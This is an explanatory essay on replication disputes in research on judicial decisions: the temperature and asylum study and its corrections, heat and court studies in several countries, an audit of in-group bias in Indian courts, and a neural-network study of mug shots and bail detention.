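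One supporting argument was weak from the start because it relied on a negligible difference between female and male judges. The estimate was slightly larger for female judges (−1.128) than for male judges (−1.064), which Saberian took as a sign that heat was affecting the judges and not the applicants or their lawyers. The thesis reports this difference as statistically significant, but the gap of 0.064 is far smaller than the two standard errors, 0.494 and 0.330.

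### Wrong cities, wrong hours and withdrawn claims

The legal scholar Holger Spamann reviewed the published data and code in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”* (2022). He first ran the code unchanged and got the published estimate. He then corrected the mistakes in stages and extended the analysis to more years.

| Version of the analysis | Cases | Effect of 10°F on grants (percentage points) | Standard error |
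|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 206,924 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Correct cities and local time | 202,963 | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Also keeps cases without pollution readings | 248,587 | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Also uses fresh data from government agencies | 267,222 | −0.48 | 0.29 |
| Also limited to judges' grants and denials | 138,938 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Same method, 1990–2019 | 695,084 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Also uses hearing dates and fiscal years | 606,754 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

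Seven courts had weather or pollution data from distant cities. For example, the court in Arlington, Virginia, had readings from Arlington, Texas. The 6am to 4pm temperature average also used Greenwich time. In winter, that window runs from 1am to 11am in New York and from 10pm to 8am in Los Angeles, so the "daytime" temperature for Los Angeles mostly covered the night before the workday. Correcting both errors removed more than a third of the temperature effect.

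The researchers also had no carbon monoxide readings for 2001, so their regression dropped all 47,555 cases decided that year. Spamann kept such cases by entering zero for each missing reading and adding a variable to mark it as missing. He also stopped the code from switching between nearby stations from day to day. After these changes, the estimate fell to −0.48.

Heyes and Saberian had also counted withdrawn claims (20 percent of the total) and abandoned claims (7 percent) as denials by the judge. When Spamann kept only the cases that judges had granted or denied, the estimate fell to −0.39 and the standard error rose to 0.36, so the data for 2000–2004 no longer showed a clear effect.

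Oddly, these corrections made the effect smaller. Temperatures from the wrong city or the wrong hours are poor measures of what a judge experienced, and such errors normally make a real effect look smaller than it is. Counting withdrawn claims as denials should do the same, as David Roodman, an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, points out in a review of the dispute, *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025). If heat lowers grants by 2 percentage points among the cases that judges decide, and half the cases in the file never reach a decision, the fall across the whole file is only 1 point. Removing the undecided cases, almost half of Spamann's sample, should therefore have roughly doubled the estimate. It fell by a fifth instead, although a change of that size could be due to chance.

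The last mistake was that Heyes and Saberian treated the date in their file as the day of the hearing, when it was the day the judge formally completed the case. Spamann found that the two dates matched in only half of the cases decided on their merits. In 40 percent, the judge completed the case after the last hearing, sometimes because the judge took time to write a decision.

This matters because the weather cannot change a hearing date that the court set months earlier, but it might affect when a judge finishes the paperwork. In correspondence with Roodman, Spamann gave the example that some judges may find it painful to refuse people to their faces, so they put off likely refusals and write them later, on days too hot to go out. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even if heat never changed the result of a case. Nobody has shown that judges do this, but the original analysis could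 not rule it out.

Spamann switched to hearing dates only in his longer sample. He also switched from calendar to fiscal years there, and the two changes together moved the estimate from 0.27 to 0.30. Roodman applied both changes to the 2000–2004 cases, and the estimate went from −0.39 to almost exactly zero. The standard error was 0.44, so it is hard to tell how much the wrong dates had contributed.

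Extending the sample to 1990–2019 was the most informative step. The estimate became positive, and even Spamann's most cautious 95 percent interval, −0.01 to 0.82, is far from the original estimate of −1.075. A quarter of the cases come from New York, and one month's weather resembles the next's, so the data contain less information than the same number of independent cases would. The interval allows for this. Spamann doesn't conclude that heat makes judges more generous, because the interval still just includes zero.

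He also examined 471,897 federal criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. An extra 10°F changed the chance of a prison sentence by 0.12 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35, and had no detectable effect on sentence length.

### The exclusion of Chinese applicants

Heyes and Saberian's *Correction to “Temperature and Decisions”* (2022) corrected the outcomes, locations and clock times, and acknowledged Spamann's evidence that the finding did not extend to other years. But it described the main results as "qualitatively unchanged". The new estimate for 2000–2004 was −0.974 (standard error 0.482), close to the original.

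They got this result by leaving out applicants from China. The original study had included these applicants, who made up a quarter of the corrected sample. When Spamann put them back, the estimate was −0.37 (standard error 0.38). The correction also kept the completion dates.

Heyes and Saberian's stated reason was a 1996 law that opened asylum to people fleeing coercive population control, such as forced sterilisation. Most successful Chinese applicants relied on it. Congress allowed only 1,000 such grants a year, and Heyes and Saberian wrote that judges assessed these claims by different criteria and on clearer evidence. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion, so the weather could sway them less.

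In the records, one judge never granted asylum to a Chinese applicant, another did so 90 percent of the time, and the rest were spread evenly in between. Roodman also found that New York judges who were lenient with Chinese applicants were usually lenient with everyone else. If differences between judges reflect discretion in other cases, they almost certainly do in Chinese cases too.

An effect of −0.97 for three-quarters of the cases and −0.37 for all of them implies an effect of about +1.5 for the remaining quarter. If judges had less discretion in those cases, that would explain an effect near zero, but not a large one in the opposite direction. When Roodman ran the regression on Chinese applicants alone, the estimate was indeed strongly positive. Nobody has explained why hot weather would help Chinese applicants and harm everyone else.

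The new result is also fragile. It is 2.02 standard errors from zero, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Roodman recalculated the standard error to allow for correlation between cases in the same city and between cases in the same month, as the original article had said it would do. The standard error rose to 0.543, which he considers a modest change, but the confidence interval then includes zero.

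### Four kinds of replication

"Replication" can refer to several different exercises. Roodman classifies them by whether the new work changes the method, the data or both, following a scheme by the economist Michael Clemens.

| Kind | Method | Data | Example from the asylum dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Same | Same sample | Checking whether the code did what the article described |
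| Reproduction | Same | New sample from the same population | None in pure form; restoring the 2001 cases comes closest |
| Reanalysis | Different | Same population | Treating missing pollution readings differently |
| Extension | Same | Different population | Adding cases from 1990 to 2019 |

The scheme helps to separate mistakes from disagreements. Verification revealed the errors involving the wrong Arlington and the withdrawn claims, and Heyes and Saberian corrected both. Reanalysis is more open to argument. For example, Roodman criticises Spamann's treatment of missing pollution readings because it can bias the other estimates. However, he also found that dropping the pollution measures barely changed either side's results.

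An extension tests whether a finding holds elsewhere. If the finding doesn't hold there, it may still be correct for its original time and place. Roodman therefore counts the exclusion of Chinese applicants as an extension to a narrower population, not as correcting an error. He also ran his own extension on California parole hearings from 2016 to 2019. Heyes and Saberian's corrected estimate for 2012–2015 was −3.57 points per 10°F, and the same method gave −0.42 (standard error 0.78) for the later years.

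Roodman concluded that someone who had reasonably changed their mind after reading the 2019 article should now return fully to their earlier view. He did not try to decide whether temperature ever affects judges.

### Publication bias and the placebo tests

Roodman concludes that the only viable explanation for the combined results is "filtration", his term for any process that makes striking results more likely to be reported than others. The best-known form is publication bias, in which journals prefer positive findings and researchers don't submit the rest. Filtration can also happen within one project, when researchers try several reasonable analyses and report the one that gives a striking result. It doesn't require dishonesty. Heyes has co-written several studies of the problem in economics.

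Roodman retells a 1957 demonstration in which the biologist LaMont Cole analysed 120 random numbers as if they were hourly readings of a unicorn's metabolism. Cole found no daily rhythm at first, so he adjusted for the moon rising about an hour later each night and smoothed the data. The data then showed a peak at 3am. Each adjustment was standard and had a plausible reason.

Several features of the asylum study made Roodman suspect something similar. The researchers had not registered a plan in advance, and they offered little explanation of how outdoor heat would affect people indoors. In related studies, Heyes and his co-authors had presented pollution as the cause and temperature as a control, while this study did the reverse. The researchers also had nine environmental measures to choose from. If nine independent measures have no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant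 at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent.

That calculation fits the 2022 estimate better than the original, which was almost four standard errors from zero, a result that nine attempts would rarely produce by luck. Coding errors may have contributed, as may some real pattern in when courts closed their files, so "the only viable explanation" seems slightly too strong. But filtration helps explain why the errors survived, because researchers have much less reason to look for mistakes when a result pleases them than when it disappoints them.

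The study could pass its placebo tests even if temperature has no effect on asylum decisions. The hot days in its data might contain slightly more refusals by chance. That pattern would disappear if the temperatures were replaced with readings from 100 days later or from the other side of the country, but a real effect would also disappear. Roodman therefore points out that a successful placebo test cannot distinguish a true relationship from filtered randomness.

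Robustness tests are better suited to detecting a chance result than an error in the data. Every test here used the same file, with the same withdrawn claims and completion dates, so dropping California or changing the fixed effects could not reveal a mistake in that file. The 1990–2019 cases were more informative than any number of further tests on the original file because new data could expose such a mistake.

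Corrections are also published slowly. Spamann had released his criticism, *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (Or Other Weather)*, by July 2020, but the journal published it only in October 2022. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says in its note on Roodman's review (2025) that he also discusses the incentives that make it hard for academic journals to settle such disputes.

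### Texas, India and New South Wales

The asylum finding has not held up, but studies of other courts disagree about whether heat affects rulings. *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (Evans and Siminski, 2020) applied similar methods to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, Australia. An extra 10°C (18°F) raised the chance of a guilty verdict by 0.07 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out a rise of more than 0.28 points. The study found no effect on the type or severity of sentences either.

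They too could have reported an effect with a different analysis. When their fixed effects did not account for the seasons, the rise was 0.65 points and highly significant. When they split the cases into 16 types of crime, only theft gave a significant result, about what chance would produce. They reported both results but based their conclusion on the analysis that allowed for seasons in each court. In their paper, which eventually appeared in *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*, they also warned that publication bias makes studies like theirs less visible.

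However, the verdicts may not have been a sensitive test. Courts found 89 percent of all defendants guilty, and 99 percent of those charged with the most common offence, driving over the alcohol limit. With so few acquittals, a judge's mood could hardly have affected the verdicts. Sentences are better evidence because judges have more choice over them.

Behrer and Bolotnyy (2024), in *Heat and law enforcement*, found the opposite in Texas, using records of more than 10 million arrests between 2010 and 2017. On hot days, judges dismissed fewer cases, gave longer prison sentences and imposed higher fines. Prosecutors' charging decisions did not appear to change, perhaps because prosecutors work in teams and take several days to decide. They suggest that heat might affect judges who work indoors because some Texas courtrooms still relied on window air conditioners in 2021, and because hot nights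 disturb sleep.

The Texas study has some of the same weaknesses as the asylum study. It uses the temperature on the day judges made or filed their decisions. If the decision and filing dates often differ, judges may have chosen some of the dates, as they may have in the asylum study. Some dismissals happen because a witness fails to appear. Behrer and Bolotnyy argue that this would only add noise, but that is true only if heat doesn't affect whether witnesses appear.

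Craigie, Taraz and Zapryanova (2023), in *Temperature and convictions*, found more convictions on hotter days in India. They say they can't tell whether heat affects judges directly or changes how witnesses, defendants or prosecutors behave in court. The answer would affect any remedy, since a judge who rules correctly on worse testimony doesn't need correcting.

An abstract published by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects government records, makes a similar claim based on a study of 1.5 million decisions by US judges. It reports that immigration judges granted 1.4 percent more asylum petitions on the day after their city's American football team won than on the day after it lost, and granted fewer when the weather was bad. The football effect appeared only among applicants without lawyers. Spamann's analysis of the same courts found no sign of a weather effect, which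 is a reason for caution about the weather result.

Roodman notes that the Texas and Indian findings have not been scrutinized as closely as the asylum study. Heat may well affect some courts, especially those with poor cooling. But treating the two positive results as confirmation of a general effect would be premature until someone has checked their dates, outcomes and weather matching in the same detail.

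### Errors that a program could catch

Several of the asylum study's mistakes were easy to find by checking the data against independent information. A program could measure the distance from each court to its weather station and flag every pair more than 20 miles apart, which would have caught the use of the wrong Arlington. It could also check that temperatures peak in the afternoon, since hourly readings in Greenwich time would make New York appear hottest in the evening. A count of cases by year would have shown that 2001 was missing.

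The withdrawn claims would take more effort to detect. The study counted 206,924 decisions, but official statistics show that immigration judges decided only 149,164 asylum applications on their merits in fiscal years 2000 to 2004. A program with access to those statistics could detect the mismatch. No program could have corrected the error from the published data file alone, because the file did not record how each case had ended.

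The date error is the most likely to go unnoticed, because completion dates look like hearing dates and the article described them that way. Spamann himself learned of it from a reviewer. A program that reran the original code would repeat every error and report a successful replication. A program that wrote new code from the article's description might avoid using the wrong Arlington, but it would still repeat the date error unless it compared the file with other court records or consulted someone who knew how judges close cases.

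Smaller slips are common even in careful work, and a program that checks documents for consistency could find many of them. Saberian's thesis puts a California weather station 4,239 miles from Hartford, Connecticut. That is more than the width of the mainland United States, so the figure is probably in kilometres. Roodman could not reproduce one of Spamann's estimates from the posted code, and Spamann could not explain why. Roodman's review gives the original parole estimate as −1.560 in one place and −0.974 in another. None of these slips changes a conclusion, and how reliably AI agents find errors that do change one is a separate question.

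Excluding Chinese applicants is a different problem because it is a choice, which the code can carry out without error. An automated search for significant results would quickly find similar exclusions, and a language model could supply a plausible reason for each. Readers could judge such a result only if the program recorded every version of the analysis it had tried.

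## Shared identity in five million Indian criminal cases

An audit of India's criminal courts tested whether judges are more likely to acquit defendants who share their religion, sex or surname. The law gives no weight to such a match, so any favouritism would be an extraneous influence. The audit found almost no effect, whereas the parole and asylum disputes both began with reports of a striking effect that later studies found to be smaller or did not find.

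For *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2023), Ash, Asher and colleagues collected 77 million records for 2010 to 2018 from eCourts, the Indian government's online case system. They kept only criminal cases, which have a single defendant who clearly wants to be acquitted. They then removed bail rulings, cases they could not link to a judge, names they could not classify and courts with only one judge at the time. This left 5.7 million cases for studying religion and 5.3 million for gender.

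### Inferring religion from names

The researchers trained a neural network to infer religion and sex from names. It reads each name letter by letter in both directions, so it can learn, for example, that Khan is a Muslim surname and Khanna is not. They trained it on 13.7 million names labelled by sex from Delhi's voter rolls, and 1.4 million names labelled by religion from the records of a national railway exam.

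On names held back from training, the program had a balanced accuracy of 97.5 percent for gender and 98 percent for religion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates for each group. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a program that labeled everyone non-Muslim would be right about nine times in ten.

The researchers left a name unlabelled if the program's confidence was below 65 percent. The program labelled nearly all judges, but it could classify only 80 percent of defendants by religion and 74 percent by gender, mostly because clerks had left out a first or last name. An annotator checked 100 court names for each trait by hand and agreed with 97 percent of the labels. If Muslims were as common among the names checked for religion as among defendants generally, only about 15 of those names were Muslim, too few to measure how often the program misses them.

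### Comparing judges in the same court and month

In these courts, the police station and the charge determine which courtroom gets a case, and judges rotate between courtrooms every several months. Neither side can easily choose a judge, so the researchers treat the assignment as close to random. Their balance test supports this, since Muslim and non-Muslim defendants were equally likely to get a Muslim judge (a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1).

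For religion, they estimated this equation:

Y = β₁J + β₂D + β₃(J × D) + φ + ζ + δX + ε

Y is 1 if the defendant was acquitted, J is 1 if the judge is non-Muslim, and D is 1 if the defendant is non-Muslim. The fixed effects φ and ζ account for differences between courts in each month and between criminal charges, X is a set of controls such as gender, and ε covers everything else.

The coefficient of interest, β₃, measures judges' favouritism towards their own group. Suppose Muslim judges acquit 20 percent of Muslims and 18 percent of non-Muslims, while non-Muslim judges acquit 17 percent of Muslims and 18 percent of non-Muslims. Non-Muslim judges then acquit Muslims 3 percentage points less often than Muslim judges do, but acquit non-Muslims at the same rate, so β₃ is 3 points. If non-Muslim judges were harsher with both groups by the same amount, β₃ would be zero.

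The table gives the main estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the rounded standard errors.

| What judge and defendant share | Effect on acquittals (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Religion | −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.5 |
| Religion, with fixed effects for judges | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Religion, clear outcomes only | 0.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
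| Surname | 0.0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Rare surname, compared with a common one | 3.3 | 0.4 to 6.2 |

Ash and colleagues rule out favouritism of more than 0.6 points by gender or religion. Sharing a religion or gender with the judge also made no clear difference to how quickly a case was decided. The researchers did find that male judges acquitted slightly fewer defendants of both sexes than female judges did.

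Almost three-quarters of the cases had vague endings such as "disposed", which the main analysis counted as not acquitted. This could have hidden some favouritism, just as counting withdrawn claims as denials could have hidden an effect of heat on asylum rulings. The row for clear outcomes covers only the 1.3 million cases that had them, about 69 percent of which ended in acquittal. The estimate was still zero, but the interval was wider, so for these cases the data can rule out only effects larger than about 1 point.

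Studies with similar designs in other countries have often found effects of 5 to 20 percentage points. To compare them, Ash and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. The average across nine earlier studies was 0.24 standard deviations. At an acquittal rate of 18 percent, the standard deviation is √(0.18 × 0.82), or about 0.38, so the equivalent effect in India would be about 9 points. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to 0.046, or 1.8 points, which is still three times the largest effect consistent with the Indian data.

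This null result is informative because the sample is so large. With 5,000 cases instead of five million, the standard error for religion would be roughly 30 times as large, or about 9 points, and an estimate of zero would be compatible with most of the effects in the earlier studies.

### Ramadan and rare surnames

The researchers released several versions of the study, and their claims became narrower over time. The earliest version, *Measuring Gender and Religious Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2022, text dated May 2021), uses both the assignment of cases and changes in the group of judges at a court. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, the researchers dropped the second method because courts whose judges had recently changed tended to see newer cases, so a difference after the change could come from the cases rather than the judges.

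The surname result also changed between versions. The researchers used surnames as a rough proxy for caste, which they could not infer reliably. The August 2021 version, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, reports that defendants who shared the judge's surname were acquitted 2 percentage points more often. In the 2023 paper, the effect is zero when every case counts equally, because common names such as Kumar and Singh dominate the data and indicate little about caste. When every surname counts equally, the effect is 1.2 to 1.4 points and comes from the rare surnames.

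This effect may not be due to caste. A judge and a defendant with the same rare surname may be relatives, as the paper acknowledges. Surnames can also miss much of any caste bias. *Caste Aside*, a study of the Patna High Court by Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, found that most people in the records had names that did not indicate a caste.

The published abstract no longer includes the Ramadan result. Both the August 2021 and 2023 versions report suggestive evidence that judges favour their own religious group during Ramadan. In the 2023 paper, this favouritism is 1.9 points higher than in other months (standard error 1.0, p = 0.09). With fixed effects for court and year instead of court and month, the increase is 2.3 points and is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

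The abstract of the version in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, by Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025), does not mention Ramadan. It reports "tight zero effects" for gender and religion, even in settings where identity may be especially salient, and keeps only the effect among people with rare surnames. The abstract does not explain the change, and the researchers may have dropped the Ramadan result or considered it too weak to highlight.

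The 2023 paper contains several reasons to give the Ramadan result less weight. In the same regression, judges appear to disfavour their own religious group by 0.4 points outside Ramadan. Adding this to the Ramadan effect gives total favouritism of 1.5 points during Ramadan, which is not significantly different from zero. The researchers also tested three other settings where identity might matter more, including crimes against women and cases where the victim and the defendant had different religions. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.10 by luck alone is 34 percent.

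The Ramadan test also has a weaker design than the main analysis. It uses the judge who decided the case, while the main analysis uses the judge who first received it. About half of the cases changed judges in between, and the argument for random assignment covers only the first judge. Judges may also have some control over whether they rule during Ramadan or after it, the same problem that completion dates caused in the asylum study.

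*Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023), a related study of about half a million cases, found that fasting makes judges more lenient in general. This is the opposite of what one would expect if hunger made judges refuse parole. It is also compatible with a null result on favouritism, because a judge who acquits more people of every religion is not favouring any group. *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction* (Wu, 2026) confirmed the main estimate, but found that it was no longer statistically significant when the standard errors allowed for correlation between cases in the same month. Ramadan comes once a year, so even a large dataset contains few separate Ramadans to compare.

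### How labelling errors shrink a gap

A null result could also come from bad labels. If a program assigned religions at random, the people it labelled Muslim and non-Muslim would have the same acquittal rate however biased the judges were. Less serious labelling errors would shrink any real gap in acquittal rates without removing it.

The amount of shrinkage is easy to derive. Let a be the acquittal rate of Muslims and b that of non-Muslims. Let p be the share of people labelled Muslim who really are Muslim, and q the share of people labelled non-Muslim who really are non-Muslim. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the acquittal rates in the labelled groups are:

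Labelled Muslim: pa + (1 − p)b

Labelled non-Muslim: (1 − q)a + qb

Subtracting the second from the first gives (p + q − 1)(a − b). The true gap is therefore multiplied by p + q − 1, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones.

Suppose there are 10,000 defendants, of whom 1,500 are Muslim, and judges acquit 10 percent of Muslims and 20 percent of non-Muslims. A program that classifies 98 percent of each group correctly labels 1,640 people Muslim, 170 of them wrongly. Judges acquit 181 of these 1,640 people (147 Muslims and 34 non-Muslims), or 11.04 percent. They acquit 1,669 of the other 8,360, or 19.96 percent. The measured gap is therefore 8.9 points instead of 10. It equals the true gap multiplied by p + q − 1, which is 0.893 here, where p (0.896) is the share of people labeled Muslim who are Muslim and q (0.996) is the share of people labeled non-Muslim who are non-Muslim.

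The Indian study also requires labels for judges. Only about 7 percent of the judges are Muslim, so if a program labels them with 98 percent accuracy, about a fifth of those it labels Muslim would be non-Muslim. Errors in labelling judges and defendants each shrink the estimate of favouritism by some factor, and if the errors are independent, the two factors multiply. The table shows the combined effect for programs of different accuracy, assuming that 15 percent of defendants are Muslim.

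| Accuracy in each group | Share of the effect left after errors for defendants | After errors for judges | After both | True favouritism that would appear as 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 89 percent | 79 percent | 70 percent | 0.9 points |
| 95 percent | 76 percent | 58 percent | 44 percent | 1.3 points |
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 40 percent | 24 percent | 2.6 points |

At the accuracy Ash and colleagues report, the upper limit on religious favouritism would therefore rise from 0.6 to about 0.9 points, still far below the effects in most earlier studies. But a program with 90 percent accuracy would have hidden three-quarters of any favouritism, no matter how many cases were studied.

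### How labelling errors create a gap

Errors that depend on the case can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose judges acquit 20 percent of both groups, so 300 of the 1,500 Muslim defendants go free. Suppose also that clerks often shorten the names of people who are acquitted, and the program mistakes 30 percent of acquitted Muslims for non-Muslims but only 2 percent of the other Muslims. It labels all non-Muslims correctly.

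The program now labels 1,386 defendants as Muslim, of whom 210 (15.2 percent) were acquitted. The acquittal rate among those labelled non-Muslim is 20.8 percent. An auditor would report that Muslims were 5.6 percentage points less likely to be acquitted, even though the judges treated both groups identically.

The Indian design partly protects against this. If clerks shorten names equally often for Muslim and non-Muslim judges, the false gap is the same for both and cancels out of β₃. The program's only input is also the name, so the charge and the verdict cannot affect its output.

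Language models often do harder labelling tasks, such as reading a whole judgment to decide whether the defendant showed remorse. The judgment usually includes the verdict, and a model may be more likely to find remorse when the text shows that the judge was lenient. The labels would then predict leniency partly because the model had used leniency to make them. Removing the verdict before labelling would help, although the judge's wording may still reveal it.

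The analyst also has to choose a model and a prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions across 37 labelling tasks. The risk ranged from 31 percent for the best models with 70 billion parameters to 50 percent for models with one billion, barely below the 52.5 percent for labels assigned at random. The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5 percent for detecting humour to above 65 percent for some models on tasks such as judging political ideology.

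Newer models label text more accurately, but accuracy alone may not solve the problem. On several tasks, the risk exceeded 50 percent even though the labels scored above 0.93 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The shrinkage formula helps explain this, since a few errors matter a lot when one group is rare or the true effect is small. An analyst who tries many prompts can also keep the one that gives the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose the model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they tested.

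### Limits of the null result

The estimate from India is an average over judges. If half of them favoured defendants of their own religion by 4 points and the other half disfavoured them by the same amount, the average would be zero, but a defendant's chances would still depend on which judge heard the case.

*The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias* (Yoresh and Zou, 2026) used the same records to estimate each judge's favouritism separately. The estimates were spread almost evenly around zero. The advantage of sharing the judge's religion was 7.5 points larger with a judge at the 75th percentile than with one at the 25th.

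Chance could account for much of that spread. Judges in Yoresh and Zou's full sample decided a little over 300 cases on average, of which about 47 would have had Muslim defendants. At an acquittal rate of 12 percent, the gap between one judge's acquittal rates for Muslim and non-Muslim defendants has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/47 + 1/266)), or about 5 percentage points. Even if no judge favoured either group, the middle half of the estimates would then span about 7 points. Yoresh and Zou pulled uncertain estimates towards the average to correct for this, but they report that the correction hardly changed the distribution. They excluded judges with fewer than 100 cases from this analysis, which should reduce the problem, though a judge with exactly 100 would have only about 15 Muslim defendants.

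The evidence on the causes of bias does not rely on ranking judges in this way. In Uttar Pradesh, judges who were exposed to Hindu-Muslim riots during their first five years of service became 17.5 percent more likely to acquit defendants of their own religion. Those who had worked alongside colleagues of another religion in those years did not show this effect. If this holds up, some judges favour defendants of their own religion even though the national average effect is near zero.

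The design also cannot detect a bias that all judges share. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges alike acquitted 15 percent of Muslims and 20 percent of equally guilty non-Muslims, β₃ would be zero. The similar raw acquittal rates, 17.7 percent for Muslims and 17.0 percent for non-Muslims, do not rule out such a bias, because nobody knows how many defendants in each group were guilty. If the police charged Muslims on weaker evidence, for example, fair judges would acquit them more often.

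For the same reason, the study implies only that appointing more Muslim judges would probably not change the average acquittal rate of Muslim defendants much. It doesn't show that the courts treat Muslims fairly, and Ash and colleagues say explicitly that they have not ruled out discrimination in policing, charging, sentencing or appeals.

The analysis also leaves out some cases. According to Justice Hub's *E-Courts dataset (2010-2018)*, 50 to 75 percent of criminal cases were matched to a judge, depending on the jurisdiction. Courts with only one judge are also excluded, because there is no second judge for comparison. Favouritism could be more common in those courts, and the analysis would not detect it.

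Bail is the clearest example of a decision the study does not cover, because Ash and colleagues removed bail rulings from their data. Their result therefore neither supports nor undermines a finding about bail. Another working paper found that Indian judges who had lived through communal riots in early childhood were more likely to deny bail. Kumar (2021) discusses research on bail alongside the study of convictions and argues that the two are not necessarily contradictory.

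## Defendants' faces and detention decisions in North Carolina

The Indian audit tested influences that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) instead used a neural network to search for one in US bail decisions. They trained the network to predict from an arrest photograph alone whether a defendant would stay in jail before trial. A further procedure identified two features that people could name: how well-groomed a defendant looked and how heavy the face was. Defendants who looked better groomed or had heavier faces were jailed less often, but the study does not establish whether judges react to the features themselves.

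### A network trained on mug shots

Within a day or two of an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan downloaded records of 81,166 arrests made between January 2017 and January 2020 in Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte. With each record, the county sheriff posts a photograph of the person from the shoulders up against a grey background. About 51,000 cases remained after the researchers removed those with missing photographs or other problems.

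The researchers trained the network on 22,696 cases and tested it on 9,604 others, in which 23.3 percent of defendants stayed in jail. Nobody appeared in both groups, so the network could not do well by memorising faces. The researchers also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, to guard against choosing a model that suited the test cases by luck. The main results were similar in the set-aside cases.

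A second model used the case record (current charge, prior convictions, age and sex). The researchers then combined the two models and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen detained defendant a higher predicted risk of detention than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The combined model scored 0.780 and the photograph-only model scored 0.625.

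### What "up to half" means

The study's best-known claim is that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Two calculations put the share at 44.6 percent and 27 percent. The first compares how far each model scores above guessing: (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5). The second uses R², the share of all variation in the decisions that a model explains, which was 0.03 for the photograph alone and 0.11 for both models together.

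Both percentages are shares of the variation the models could predict, which was only 11 percent of the total (R² = 0.11). The photograph explains only about 3 percent of the total. The abstract of an earlier version, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science* (2022), gave the face's share of the predictable variation as "nearly half", and the published abstract has the weaker "up to half".

Chicago Booth's *What's the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?*, an article for general readers, reports that as much as 45 percent of the model's predictive power came from the mug shot alone. Some of that information overlaps with the case record, because a photograph reveals a person's sex and approximate age, which the record already contains. Removing the photographs could therefore reduce the model's predictive power by much less than 45 percent.

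Other results in the study show how large such an overlap can be. The researchers paid online workers to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to how people judge faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together with age, sex and race, these ratings explain 1.6 percent of the variation in detention. The network's prediction alone explains 3.3 percent, but the two together explain only 3.7 percent. The network therefore adds about 2.1 percentage points to what the known characteristics explain, which is the main evidence that it found something new.

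Another comparison makes the network look better than it was. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest photograph-based predictions, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The first gap is between the extremes of a score that combines everything in the picture, while the second depends on a single yes-or-no fact. A fairer comparison would replace the second gap with the one between the top and bottom quarters of a score based on the whole case record.

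The researchers also showed participants pairs of real mug shots and asked them to guess which defendant the judge had detained. Participants were right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. However, the defendants in each pair had the same sex and race and were of similar age, so participants could not use those traits to guess. The network could use them, and the detention rate was 10.2 percentage points higher for men than for women.

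### Turning the pattern into words

Nobody could tell what a network like this has learned by reading its millions of numerical settings. A common tool called a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried it on a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would not show how a feature has to change to alter the prediction.

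They instead generated pairs of faces, because photographs of two real people would have differed in many irrelevant ways, and viewers could easily have focused on one of those differences. They trained two programs against each other, one that made artificial mug shots and one that tried to tell them from real ones, until the first produced realistic faces. They then started from a random artificial face and changed it in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention, while keeping it realistic. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13 percent for one face and 41 percent for the other, though both looked like versions of the same man.

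To check that the method worked, the researchers first made pairs of faces that differed in predicted age. Viewers picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Next, 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention. They guessed which person the judge would detain and were told the answer after each guess. Their accuracy was close to chance at first but reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. Because the faces were synthetic and the "right" answers came from the network, this result shows that people learned the network's pattern, not that they could predict judges' decisions.

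When the viewers described the difference in their own words, nearly 40 percent mentioned grooming, using terms such as "cleaner" and "scruffy". The researchers left the descriptions to outsiders to avoid reading their own ideas into the faces.

To look for a second feature, the researchers matched detained defendants with released ones who had the same grooming rating, and trained a new predictor on the matched cases. The predictor could no longer use grooming to distinguish the two groups, so the new pairs of faces differed mainly in other ways. This time, about 22 percent of the comments from 52 viewers described a rounder, wider or puffier face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced".

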